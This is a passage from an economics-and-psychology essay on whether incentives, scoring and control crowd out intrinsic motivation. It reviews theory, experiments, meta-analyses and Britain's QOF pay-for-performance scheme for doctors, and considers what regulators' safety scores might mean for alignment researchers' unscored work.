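Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would work, and two other settings offer evidence on whether size matters. One is Norwegian hospitals, where patients who are ready to leave sometimes stay because their municipality hasn't arranged care. *Using Fees to Reduce Bed-Blocking* (Kverndokk and Melberg, 2016) cites a study by Holmås and colleagues of the period when only some hospitals fined municipalities for these delays. Holmås and colleagues used changes in the areas that hospitals served to estimate the fines' effect, and concluded that the fines had crowded out the municipalities' motivation to take patients promptly.

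In 2012 a national reform introduced a compulsory fee of 4,000 kroner a day from the first day of delay. Days of blocked beds fell by 58% from 2011 to 2012. Frey and Jegen's diagram would predict this if the old fines were in the dip and the new fee was beyond it. But the reform also moved 560 million kroner from hospital budgets to the municipalities so that they could offer suitable care, which probably caused some of the improvement.

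Wollbrant and colleagues measured recycling across a range of refunds rather than at just two. After Sweden withdrew its half-krona coin in 2010, cans with a one-krona deposit replaced those with a half-krona deposit at different speeds in different shops, and the average refund per can rose gradually from 0.5 to 1 krona. Using monthly data from 485 shops, covering about 27 million visits to recycle, they found that returns rose with the refund, fell as it went from about 0.7 to 0.85 kronor, and then rose again. At an average level of support for the Green Party, which they used as a proxy for environmental motivation, the dip was about 1,093 cans a month per shop. It was deeper where the Green vote was higher, as one would expect if there was more motivation to crowd out.

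The Swedish data have the advantage that nobody knew they were in a study. The curve also differs from Frey and Jegen's diagram, in which the damage begins with the first payment. The Swedish curve dips in the middle of the range, which suggests a more gradual process. It is less clear why an individual would respond to the average refund in this way, since no can ever carried a deposit of 0.7 kronor. Wollbrant and colleagues' main candidate explanations include what recycling for money signals about a person. They describe the literature on crowding out as inconclusive.

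### Supervision at work

Barkema's 1995 study of 116 managers in Dutch firms in 1985 is closer to the situation of a professional under appraisal. Barkema measured effort by hours worked, and control by how regularly and formally superiors evaluated a manager and how well defined the criteria were. Frey and Jegen hypothesize that control does the most harm in a personal relationship, where being checked implies that a superior doesn't value the person's competence.

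The results followed the predicted order. Closer control went with longer hours when a parent company supervised the managers, and with shorter hours when the firm's own chief executive did. There was no significant effect when the board of directors supervised them.

This is a fairer test of Frey's condition than the others, because we can identify a manager's supervisor without knowing how hard the manager works. But the data don't establish causation. A chief executive who notices that a manager has slackened may start to evaluate him more formally, which would produce the same negative relationship, while a distant parent company might not notice. Hours are also a crude measure of effort and reveal little about motivation. Motivation could have fallen under a parent company too, with the price effect outweighing the loss and hours still rising. If the pattern does hold more widely, a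 rating from a distant body would do little harm by itself, but more once a direct superior used it to judge a subordinate.

### Crowding in

The evidence that outside arrangements can strengthen motivation is thinner. Frey and colleagues compared tax evasion across all 26 Swiss cantons, which differ in how much citizens can decide directly through meetings, initiatives and referenda. They used data from 1965, 1970 and 1978 and controlled for the usual determinants of evasion. The share of income that people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below average in the cantons with the most direct democracy and 4 points above average in those with the least. Frey and Jegen's explanation is that a constitution that trusts citizens fosters civic virtue. The causation could easily run the other way, since places with strong civic habits may be more inclined to give citizens a direct say. The cantons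 also didn't introduce these rights as an incentive to pay tax, so the result is better evidence about trust in general than about how to design a reward.

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (1999) varied the strength of legal enforcement in a model of contracts and then in the laboratory. One player decides whether to offer a contract, and the other decides whether to keep it. A player who breaches may have to pay a cost, with a probability that depends on the level of enforcement. When enforcement was weak, players had to choose their partners carefully, and trustworthiness increased. Near-perfect enforcement deterred breaches without any visible crowding effect. Intermediate enforcement did worst, because players could rely neither on the law nor on each other. But under weak enforcement, being trustworthy also gets a person chosen as a partner, so some of what looks like crowding in may be a response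 to another outside incentive.

Austin and Gittell's comparative case study of airlines deals directly with measurement. Under standard theory, airlines should trace each delay as exactly as possible to its source. Austin and Gittell found that airlines which did so had worse on-time performance. The most successful airline recorded delays caused by its staff under the general heading "team delay". Frey and Jegen hold that this crowded in people's willingness to help other units, whereas exact attribution led to finger-pointing and cover-ups. A simpler explanation could be that motivation never changed and staff under exact attribution just spent their time avoiding blame. The study also covered few airlines, and the cooperation may have come before the "team delay" label, since an airline whose units already got on well could more easily use a vague category.

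## Bénabou and Tirole: what an incentive tells people

Frey's theory assumes that people lose motivation when an incentive makes them feel controlled. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole instead derive the loss from ordinary reasoning, without assuming that anyone dislikes incentives as such. In their 2003 model, people draw conclusions about a task, or about themselves, from the fact that someone thought a reward was necessary. In their 2006 model, people worry about what others will conclude about them.

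In *Recitation 10 Notes*, Gitmez (2017) explained the 2003 idea to economics students at MIT using their own final exam. Suppose a teaching assistant who has seen the exam picks out one student and offers him $100 for scoring 90 or more. The money gives him a reason to study. But he may also conclude that the exam is hard and that the assistant doubts he will study enough without the money, which could discourage him.

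### A manager who knows more than the researcher

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) model this as a game between two players, such as a manager and a researcher. The manager learns something about the task or the researcher, then picks a policy, such as a bonus, closer supervision or more freedom. The researcher, who has some information of her own, sees the policy, infers what the manager must know to have picked it, and decides whether to do the task. Bénabou and Tirole call this inference the looking-glass self, a phrase from Charles Cooley, who argued in 1902 that people learn about themselves by taking another person's perspective.

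In the main version, the researcher succeeds with probability θ if she tries. Success is worth V to her and W to the manager, who pays a bonus b out of his share. Trying costs her c. If she knew c, she would try whenever θ(V + b) ≥ c, and a bonus could only help. But only the manager knows c. She has to rely on an estimate, ĉ(σ, b), which depends on a private signal σ (whatever she has heard or felt about the task) and on the bonus itself. She tries if

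θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ(σ, b).

The bonus now appears on both sides because it makes success more valuable but may also make her think the task is worse than she had expected.

The same reasoning applies if she doesn't know V, and that case is easier to illustrate. Suppose a manager wants a researcher to learn a new method for inspecting models. The numbers here are invented. Learning the method costs her 10 and is certain to succeed. The method is worth 14 to her if it lasts and 6 if it soon becomes obsolete, and she will find out which only years later. The manager already knows, and he gains 10 either way if she learns it. Half of such methods last. Colleagues speak well of 90% of the lasting methods and 30% of the others, and the manager doesn't know what she has heard from them.

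| Researcher's situation | What she thinks the method is worth | Smallest bonus that gets her to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard good reports, no bonus in question | 12 | 0 |
| Heard bad reports, no bonus in question | 7 | 3 |
| Manager has offered a bonus of 4 | 6 | 4 |

If the method will last, the manager expects that the researcher has heard good reports, so he offers nothing. If it won't, he has more reason to pay. But a bonus shows her that the method is poor, so it has to be 4, which leaves him with 6. He can't always offer nothing, because then only the 30% of researchers who had heard good reports would learn a poor method, which would give him 3 on average. He also can't always pay when the method is poor, because offering nothing would then prove that a method was good, and he could get researchers to learn a poor one for free. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by acting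 differently, he offers nothing for a poor method about one time in seven, and a researcher who has heard bad reports and gets no offer learns the method three times in seven.

The bonus does work in the short run. With a poor method, the researcher is certain to learn it if he pays and has a 60% chance of learning it if he doesn't. But because she draws conclusions from the bonus, she now needs a bonus of 4, when she would otherwise have needed at most 3. The greater harm comes later. If he asks her to learn a related method without a bonus, she will remember that the last one needed a bonus, and she may refuse even if she was originally willing to work for nothing. Bénabou and Tirole therefore describe rewards as weak reinforcers in the short run and negative ones after they end. By comparing what a manager would do in each situation, they prove the general result that a higher bonus never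 goes with a more attractive task. The long-run damage depends on the researcher not finding out what the task is really like by doing it, which is why the example makes her wait years.

### Trust, profitability and the two conditions

The example shows what Bénabou and Tirole call the trust effect. The manager's own gain doesn't depend on whether the method lasts. He pays because what he knows makes him doubt that she will be motivated. An early version of the model, in *Self-Confidence and Social Interactions* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2000), shows that he must also be unsure what she knows. If he could predict her response to every bonus exactly, he would offer the same one in each case, and she could infer nothing from it.

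The profitability effect arises when what the manager privately knows also affects his own gain. If he profits more from giving free rein to able staff than to others, those who get it can infer that he thinks well of them. A fixed payment can have the same effect, because he would waste it on someone he expected to fail. In this model, able staff therefore get a smaller share of their pay as bonuses. *Bonus Culture* predicts the opposite because in its model the workers, not the firm, know who is talented.

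Crowding out requires that the person offering a reward know something relevant that the recipient doesn't, and that she be more inclined to offer it when the task is unattractive or the recipient's ability is low. Economists call the second requirement a sorting condition. The Swiss waste survey would meet both conditions if residents took the payment as a sign of danger. Most jobs are less likely to meet them, because everyone with the same job description tends to get the same contract, and much of what it reveals about the job is already public. Sorting can also be reversed, with rewards offered more readily when the task is attractive or the recipient's ability is high. A manager who moves from a fixed salary to leading a new division, with pay tied to its results, will probably take the new pay as a sign of confidence in her. Rewards that weren't promised beforehand can also raise motivation,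 because the recipient learns that her work was better or mattered more than she had thought.

Researchers can check these conditions before they measure anyone's effort, but the theory needs people to read motives well. Bénabou and Tirole concede that nobody really computes equilibria, but they think people are good at working out why others treat them as they do. *Bad News* (Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2015) tested this in the laboratory with rewards that could reveal a task's difficulty. Most participants correctly took high rewards as a sign that the task was hard. This lowered their effort, while the money itself raised it, as the model predicts.

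The model also produces the kind of reverse causation that may explain Barkema's results. Managers offer the largest bonuses to the people least likely to work without them, so high bonuses and low effort can go together even if every bonus raises effort.

Penalties work in a similar way. A parent who threatens a severe punishment for smoking reveals that she expects the child to find smoking tempting. While he thinks she might catch him, the threat probably outweighs the temptation. Once he knows she can't, the threat no longer deters him, but he has still learned that smoking is tempting. A heavy penalty for skipping a safety test might suggest to staff that skipping it saves a lot of trouble, which would matter most when nobody was checking. What people learn from an incentive on one task can also affect related tasks, as when a reward for maths homework puts a child off physics homework.

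### What payment does to a good deed

The 2003 model doesn't explain blood donation well, since a blood bank has no private knowledge about what giving blood is like. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole instead consider what a good deed reveals about the person who does it. Someone who contributes an amount a to a cause, for a reward of y per unit, gets

(v_a + v_y·y)a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y).

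Here v_a is how much she values contributing, v_y is how much she values money, and C(a) is her cost of contributing. The last two terms are the value she places on her image. E(v_a | a, y) is observers' estimate of how public-spirited she is, given what she did and what she got for it, and E(v_y | a, y) is their estimate of how greedy she is. The weights μ_a and μ_y are how much she cares about these opinions, and they grow with the number of people who see what she does. The observer may be the person herself later, when she remembers what she did but not exactly why.

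A payment blurs the evidence. Observers see the contribution, but they can't tell whether devotion, greed or vanity produced it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten people. Three are devoted and value contributing at 7 but don't care about money. The other seven are mercenary and value only the money. Contributing costs everyone 10. Being known for certain as devoted, rather than as mercenary, is worth 5 to all of them, and partial certainty is worth proportionally less. For simplicity, this example leaves out the separate term for greed.

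| Reward | Devoted people who contribute | Mercenary people who contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 7 |

Without a reward, contributing proves devotion, so a devoted person gets 7 + 5 = 12, which is more than the cost, and contributes. A mercenary would get at most 5, which is less than the cost, and so doesn't contribute.

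At a reward of 8, the devoted would still need at least 3 from their image to cover the cost. But if contributing improved a person's image that much, each mercenary would get 8 + 3 = 11, and all seven would join. At most three contributors in ten would then be devoted, so contributing would no longer improve anyone's image enough. The devoted drop out, and so do the mercenaries, because the reward alone doesn't cover their costs. Nobody contributes, as long as observers would be less than 70% sure that a lone contributor was devoted.

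At 16, the mercenaries contribute even though everyone knows what they are.

The devoted value contributing at 7 in every row. The reward removes their image motive but doesn't change their devotion, so this is not crowding out of intrinsic motivation in the strict sense. The effect should also reverse when the reward ends and observers know that it has, whereas the loss in the 2003 model persists. The self-image version comes closer to a real loss of motivation, because a person who can no longer tell why she did something may revise her view of what she cares about.

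In the main version of the model, people's motives vary continuously and the effect is less abrupt. If the two values v_a and v_y are unrelated across people, observers give a contribution the weight

ρ(y) = 1/(1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²)

as evidence of public spirit, where σ_a and σ_y measure how much people differ in each. If they differ equally in both, the weight falls from 1 without a reward to 1/2 at y = 1 and 1/5 at y = 2. When people care enough about looking public-spirited, there is a range of rewards in which paying more gets less done. Beyond that range, incentives work as usual.

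Bénabou and Tirole support the model with an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could pass the money to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the increase with payment was not statistically significant. The recovery among women fits the image explanation well, because a donor who can give the money away can show that she isn't donating for it. To explain the difference between the sexes, Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about being seen as caring, but they assumed this and did not measure it.

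In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested this more directly by experimentally varying who could see the deed. They found that payment crowds out image motivation and is more likely to backfire when the deed is visible.

### Honour and stigma

The effect of an incentive also depends on how common the behaviour is. Few people risk their lives for a stranger, so those who do earn honour, and paying for such acts weakens it. Most people don't commit serious crimes, so abstaining earns no praise, but offending brings stigma. Bénabou and Tirole find that a legal penalty can strengthen the social pressure in such a case, because offenders look worse as more people comply.

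If this carries over to safety work, scoring should do the least harm to practices that nearly everyone already follows, such as running a standard test before release. Scoring these practices could even crowd in image motivation by making neglect more shameful. Spending two days investigating an odd transcript is closer to the honourable kind of act, and rewarding it could make it a weaker sign of the researcher's motives.

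In the 2006 model, making good deeds more visible brings diminishing returns, because observers know that some people care a great deal about their image and start to suspect that visible good deeds are for show. The gain from publicity eventually grows only with the cube root of visibility. This is a reason not to expect too much from publishing safety grades, even if publishing them costs little.

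### A regulator who knows less than the people it scores

A regulator probably knows less about alignment than the researchers at the companies it scores. If so, the 2003 model gives little reason to expect crowding out. A researcher who has spent years reading transcripts learns nothing from a regulator's list of twelve tests about whether that work is worthwhile. She is more likely to think that the regulator chose what it could measure. The sorting condition is doubtful too, since a regulator has no obvious reason to score dull or hopeless tasks more than interesting ones.

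Distrust may still matter, because an incentive can show the researcher what the regulator thinks of her without teaching her anything about the task. Bénabou and Tirole cite two models of this kind. In Florian Herold's, strong incentives reveal that the principal doesn't trust the agent, which is bad news for the rest of their relationship. In Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson's, people care what the principal thinks of them, and an incentive that reveals a low opinion may either reduce or increase their effort. The image channel doesn't need a well-informed regulator either. Once a company needs a good score, a colleague who sees a researcher running a scored test can't tell whether she is doing it out of conscience or for the score.

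One good objection to this reading is that it understates what a regulator can know. The 2003 mechanism only requires the researcher to know less than the regulator in some relevant respect, and a regulator that collects incident reports from every company may know which kinds of work have prevented harm elsewhere. Bénabou and Tirole expect such gaps to matter more in new occupations, and alignment research is one. But if the regulator knows more, the sorting condition may be reversed. Researchers could infer that the regulator scores a task because the task matters, which would strengthen their motivation.

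A more serious objection is that a regulator's scores reach researchers through their managers, who know things the staff don't, such as which findings executives act on and what leads to promotion. If a manager responds to a regulator's score by tying bonuses to the twelve tests, researchers may reasonably conclude that the company doesn't much value anything else. The 2003 mechanism would then operate inside the company, however little the regulator knew, and could reduce motivation for the unscored work, which is the work at risk. A manager could avoid some of this damage by rewarding researchers afterwards for discoveries nobody had asked for, although staff might come to expect such rewards if they were given regularly.

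The distrust channel may also be weaker than it looks. A rule that applies to every company reveals little about the regulator's opinion of any one of them, and even less about its opinion of a particular researcher, who might not care what a distant official thinks. If the regulator imposed a score on one company after an incident, that would reveal more. The laboratory evidence on distrust is mixed. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, people behaved much less generously when the principal ruled out their most selfish options. But *Hidden Costs of Control* reports three repetitions with 364 participants, whose results largely conflict with the original and mostly show small costs of control.

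The image channel may even favour unscored work. In the 2006 model, an unpaid deed is the clearest evidence of devotion, so if scores make the twelve tests look like mere compliance, a researcher who wants to show that she cares has more reason to investigate an odd transcript. But colleagues may not notice two days of reading that turned up nothing. The channel would then do little to protect the least visible work, and whether she did it would depend mostly on how much she valued it herself.

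## How well the crowding effect survives testing

Frey's theory and Bénabou and Tirole's models explain how an incentive could weaken motivation, but only experiments can show how often it does so and by how much. Psychologists have run more than a hundred since 1971 and have disagreed about what the results show overall. Economists have mostly studied a different question, whether pay raises output, and they disagree about that too.

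### What people do once the reward stops

In Deci's 1971 experiment, some participants got $1 for each of four puzzles they completed within a set time. Their effort revealed little about their interest in the puzzles, because they were also working for the money. Psychologists therefore use a free-choice measure, in which they end the reward, leave people free to continue the task or do something else, and record how long they continue. If people who were rewarded stop sooner than a comparison group that never was, the reward has reduced their intrinsic motivation. The other common method is to ask people how interesting they found the task.

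The method works only with people who already like the task. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation*, Deci chose puzzles that participants already persisted with. In an early experiment on drawing, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett used only about half of a group of nursery-school children, those who had shown the most interest in drawing. Children who expected an award for drawing were less interested in it afterwards, but those given a surprise award were not.

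### The dispute over rewards

In 1994 Cameron and Pierce pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis and concluded that rewards on the whole don't reduce intrinsic motivation, and that teachers had no reason to resist incentive systems in the classroom. Two years later Eisenberger and Cameron called the crowding effect largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered with *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covers 128 experiments. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they explained study by study where the two meta-analyses differed.

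The results are expressed as an effect size, d, which is the average score of rewarded people minus the average score of unrewarded people, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A negative d means the reward undermined motivation. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means the average rewarded person scores below about 66% of unrewarded people.

| Reward for an interesting task | Free choice (d) | Self-reported interest (d) |
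|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Tangible, unexpected | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Tangible, not tied to the task | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For completing the task | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| For doing well at the task | −0.28 | −0.01 (not significant) |

The −0.44 figure excludes one outlying study, and the figure in the 1999 abstract is −0.36. Rewards affected what people did much more than what they said about their interest. This calls for some caution, because we might expect people who had lost interest in a task to notice.

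Part of the dispute was about dull tasks. Deci and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because a reward can't undermine interest that people don't have, whereas Cameron and Pierce had pooled them with interesting tasks. In the eleven studies that tested both kinds of task with the free-choice measure, tangible rewards had an effect of −0.68 on interesting tasks and a non-significant 0.18 on dull ones. Weighting the two equally would give an average of about −0.25 and hide the difference. But pooling doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because when Deci and colleagues added the dull tasks to their own data, every undermining effect on free choice remained.

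Much of the remaining difference between the two analyses came from decisions about individual studies. For one experiment with young children, Cameron and Pierce used a control group in which the experimenter avoided eye contact and ignored the children's attempts to interact. Those children showed much less interest in the task than any other group, which made the rewards look harmless by comparison. Cameron and Pierce also discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4% in the later analysis.

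Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*, replied with a new meta-analysis that separated tasks by interest. The two sides had moved closer. Both now found that praise increases intrinsic motivation, and that tangible rewards reduce it when people like the task, expect the reward and can get it without doing especially well. They still disagreed about rewards for doing well, which include metric incentives. Cameron and colleagues found that such rewards left motivation unchanged or raised it, while Deci and colleagues found that they lowered it.

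Deci and colleagues add that most experiments of this type gave everyone the full reward, as if they had all done well. In six studies that gave some people less, the effect was −0.88, the largest in the meta-analysis, and they regard this as closest to real life. But people who get a reduced reward also learn that they did badly, and the comparison groups in those six studies got no such feedback. In three other studies the unrewarded people got the same negative feedback, and the reward made no significant difference. Three studies don't settle much, but they suggest that the negative feedback may cause a good part of the harm, in which case a low safety score could discourage people even with no money attached.

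In five studies that compared two ways of giving praise, informative praise raised free-choice motivation (d = 0.66) and controlling praise lowered it (d = −0.44). These studies are better evidence for Frey's distinction between support and control than most field studies of the 1990s, because the experimenters decided beforehand which version should feel controlling.

These experiments measure interest and have little to do with duty. Deci and colleagues treat motivation for dull work as a separate problem of helping people understand why the work matters so that they adopt its purpose. Reading a hundred ordinary transcripts in the hope of finding an odd one is probably closer to dull work than to solving a puzzle.

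### Motivation and the quality of work

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, pooled 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, with 212,468 people in all. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, and intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when people also had incentives. When the analysis included both, intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of quality and incentives were the better predictor of quantity.

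They also found that motivation predicted performance less strongly when incentives were directly tied to performance, which they compare to crowding out. But that link can weaken without any loss of motivation. If a bonus gets everyone on a team to run all twelve scored tests, how much each person cares no longer predicts how many they run, even if everyone cares as much as before. The correlations also can't show that motivation causes good work, since people tend to enjoy what they are good at.

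Incentives best predicted the quantity of work, which metrics can usually count, while intrinsic motivation best predicted quality, which is harder to count. The quality result is more useful for understanding unmeasured work. It fits the concern about unscored safety work, but it doesn't show that scoring reduces the motivation behind that work.

### Whether pay raises output at all

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. To compare them they converted each to a partial correlation,

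r = t/√(t² + df),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is roughly the number of observations. By convention a result is significant when t reaches about 2. With 10,000 observations a correlation of 0.02 is enough for that, but with 100 it takes about 0.20. If researchers prefer to report significant results, small studies will appear in print mainly when they happen to find large effects. This is publication bias.

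To correct for it, Cala and colleagues first fitted the line

r = β₀ + β₁·SE,

where SE is the standard error of each estimate. Without publication bias, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true value, so β₁ should be zero. They found a positive β₁, and a β₀ (the expected result of a perfectly precise study) close to zero. Methods with weaker assumptions gave much the same answer. On VoxEU they add that many negative estimates seem to be missing, and so are results that fall just short of significance. After correction, pay had no effect or a tiny one in field experiments of every kind they distinguished. In laboratory experiments the average correlation was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14.

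This doesn't prove that crowding out cancelled an increase in effort, because pay may not have increased effort in the first place. In the invented example for Frey's model, performance on the rewarded task stays at 4 when k is 1, because the damage to motivation exactly offsets the price effect. It would also stay at 4 if the incentive had no effect on anyone. Only performance on the unrewarded task distinguishes these cases, since it falls to 3 if motivation has dropped and stays at 4 if it hasn't. A study of how pay affects paid performance doesn't measure the unrewarded task.

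The results don't fit crowding out well either. If pay harms only intrinsic motivation, it should still improve performance on dull tasks, but Cala and colleagues found almost no effect there. They suggest that some people may enjoy tasks that researchers class as dull, that thinking about the reward may distract people from the work, or that errors in measuring performance may hide real effects.

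Bandiera, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Do women respond less to performance pay*, found that women respond no less than men. They also estimated the average effect of stronger performance pay on output across 18 experiments with nearly 10,000 people, on outcomes as different as teacher attendance in Kenya and condom sales in Zambia. The effect was an increase of 0.28 standard deviations, and they put the chance that the true effect is negative at about 6%.

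For groups of equal size, an effect of d corresponds to a correlation of about d/√(d² + 4), so 0.28 standard deviations is a correlation of roughly 0.14. This is at the top of the range that Cala and colleagues give for the laboratory, so the two estimates disagree less than they seem to, at least for laboratory experiments. Bandiera and colleagues also kept only experiments in which individuals did real work and each person's output was measured, whereas Cala and colleagues included school grades and blood donations, where they found pay even less effective. But Bandiera and colleagues relied on journals and established working-paper series to screen for quality, which doesn't remove publication bias. They could use data from only 16 of the 37 studies that met their criteria, and two of those 16 contained two experiments each.

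Pay probably raises countable output a little in ordinary jobs, so the strong version of crowding out, in which people do less of what they are paid for, seems uncommon. Pay could still improve the rewarded work while reducing motivation for the rest.

### Paying people to eat cookies

Publication bias could also have inflated the undermining effect, because many psychologists expected to find it. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the earlier psychological meta-analyses corrected for this bias. Deci and colleagues did include unpublished dissertations, which is a partial safeguard. But Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks*, reviewed more than 100 tests and found that the typical sample was only 15 people. An experiment with 15 people in each of two groups would detect a true effect of −0.40 less than one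 time in five, and its result would have to reach about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant.

They also objected to the choice of outcomes. An experimenter can record how long people spend on a task, how much they produce or how fast they work, and someone who solves just as many puzzles in less time has become faster. None of the tests in their review reported all three measures. This objection is strong against claims that pay harms performance but weaker against claims about interest, because people who like puzzles tend to spend longer on them, so time is arguably the right measure.

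Their own experiment asked volunteers, who thought they were helping with market research, to taste and rate cookies with only more cookies in return. In an interview for Madrian's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson explains that one randomly chosen group learned at the start of the first session that it would get 75 cents per cookie, and at the start of the second that the pay had ended. While the pay lasted, the group rated 62% more cookies than an unpaid group and worked 29% faster. Afterwards it still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid group, at a faster rate, and spent only a little less time on them. A group that knew in advance that the pay would end showed no harm either.

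The paid group's ratings did become sloppier after the money stopped. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce suspect that people resented losing pay they had expected, though they regard this evidence as more speculative. Such resentment isn't crowding out in Frey's sense, but it was the quality of the ratings that declined, which the pay didn't depend on, so counting only cookies would not have revealed the change.

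Researchers can prevent selective reporting by registering their analysis before they see the data, as *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations* (2025) did. Each participant played a donation game with and without an incentive. The paper lists its departures from the registered plan, including a correction to the plan, which had mixed up the two sides of a coin toss. Widespread registration would make later meta-analyses easier to trust.

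### Control as a sign of distrust

Control can reduce effort even when no reward is offered and the task is not interesting. In Falk and Kosfeld's (2006) game, an agent has 120 units of money and decides how much to pass to a principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal may impose a small minimum, such as 10 units. A purely selfish agent would otherwise give nothing, so the minimum should help the principal.

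Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Many of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom of choice. Whether the principal loses overall depends on the mix of agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generous agents give 30 units when left free and 20 under a minimum of 10, while selfish ones give 0 and 10. The principal receives two units for each one given, so by imposing the minimum he loses 20 units on each generous agent and gains 20 on each selfish one. He comes out ahead only if more than half the agents are selfish.

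The effect also appears in later tests, but it is smaller. In Ploner and Ziegelmeyer's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2007), agents also held back, although the paper is subtitled "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". The published version of *Hidden Costs of Control* expands the three repetitions mentioned earlier to four, with 476 participants. It largely confirms that control has hidden costs, but finds that they are usually too small to cancel its benefits.

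Kessler and Leider's *Finding the Cost of Control* found that control hurts the principal only when four conditions hold together. People must already share a norm of high effort, one side must impose the control on the other, the control must be too weak to produce much effort by itself, and the agents must be people who don't use control when they are principals. A conscientious team under a light outside check could meet most of these conditions. But *Legitimacy of control* reports smaller hidden costs when the control isn't aimed at one particular agent, and *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports milder hidden costs when the control takes the form of impersonal rules. Both results fit the earlier point that an industry-wide rule conveys little distrust of any one researcher.

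Giving away money in a game is also very different from doing a job. *Adverse Effects of Control* (Herz and Zihlmann, 2024) reports a field experiment that is closer to real work. Monitored workers did worse on the unmonitored aspects of the job, and the intrinsically motivated ones reduced their performance more than the others. The workers could have diverted effort from the unmonitored aspects to the monitored ones. Effort diversion is less able to explain the larger drop among motivated workers, though that drop would also appear if they had been doing more unmonitored work to begin with.

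### From short experiments to professional work

Nearly all the psychological studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with children. Adults seem less susceptible. A reward for taking part in an activity had an effect of −0.43 on children's free choice and −0.21 on college students', and even the college students were not professionals. Economists have tested a wider range of people, but their best evidence on bonuses comes mostly from routine work such as picking fruit, planting trees and selling things. They have much less evidence on teams solving complex problems that the team members find interesting.

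The payments in these experiments were usually small, such as a dollar for a puzzle or 75 cents for a cookie, and the comparison group usually got nothing. A safety researcher already has a salary, so the relevant comparison for her is between that salary alone and the same salary with a score added. Few of these experiments make that comparison. The closest thing to a salary in them is a reward that doesn't depend on the task, which had no significant effect on motivation. She also has training, colleagues and a professional reputation, which might protect her motivation or might mean she has more motivation to lose.

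The short time scale of the experiments is a larger problem. When Deci and colleagues checked whether undermining in children faded, their longest category was a week or more after the reward. The effect there was at least as strong as immediately afterwards, so it isn't just a passing mood. But a week is too short to show whether people recover, get used to being scored or gradually forget why they once did more than the score required. The experiments also measure motivation after the reward is removed, a point that people under permanent scoring never reach.

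Few experiments look at unrewarded work alongside rewarded work, and even those that use the free-choice measure usually observe people on the same task that earned the reward. Most therefore don't test whether being scored on twelve tests makes someone care less about a thirteenth problem. Better evidence on that question has to come from people who have worked under indicators for years, such as doctors and teachers.

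## Doctors, teachers and civil servants under metric pay

British family doctors have worked for years under one of the largest metric incentives any profession has faced. The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) began across the National Health Service (NHS) in April 2004. It paid general practices, which are typically small organisations owned by their doctors, according to their scores on a list of indicators. The first version had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20–25% of a practice's income, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies of the scheme. The NHS later dropped many of the indicators, and in 2016 Scotland abolished the scheme while England kept it. Researchers can therefore compare what the same profession did before, during and after the payments.

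### How the framework paid

A typical indicator measured the share of patients with some condition who had received a particular kind of care or reached a particular target. One measured the share of people with diabetes whose last blood pressure reading was 150/90 or lower. A higher share earned the practice more points, up to a threshold. Practices could leave out patients for whom the care was unsuitable, such as those who couldn't tolerate a drug or had refused it.

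The NHS converted the points into money, adjusting for practice size and for how common each disease was among the practice's patients. A point was worth £75 in the first year and £125 in the second, according to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*. The clinical indicators carried up to 550 points, so in the second year an average practice could earn up to £68,750 from them. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, put the gain for the average non-salaried doctor at £23,000 a year, on top of an earlier income of about £75,000, whereas the laboratory experiments on crowding out typically paid a few dollars.

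The doctors had agreed to this. Ho and colleagues describe a bargain in which practices would deliver better care in return for more income, which both sides thought necessary because morale was low and practices struggled to recruit. Most of the indicators had wide support in the profession. The designers also didn't assume that doctors were selfish. *Financial incentives to improve the quality of primary care in the UK* (Roland, Campbell and colleagues, 2006) describes a common view among policy makers at the time that professional motivation was necessary for uniformly high standards but not sufficient.

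The QOF was a fairly supportive incentive by Frey's condition, since doctors had a say in it and mostly agreed with its aims. Even if doctors kept their motivation under the QOF, people might still lose theirs under a less welcome scheme that they had no part in designing. The NHS also published each practice's results, so both doctors' income and their reputation depended on those results, and the two effects are hard to separate in studies of the QOF.

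### What doctors and nurses told researchers

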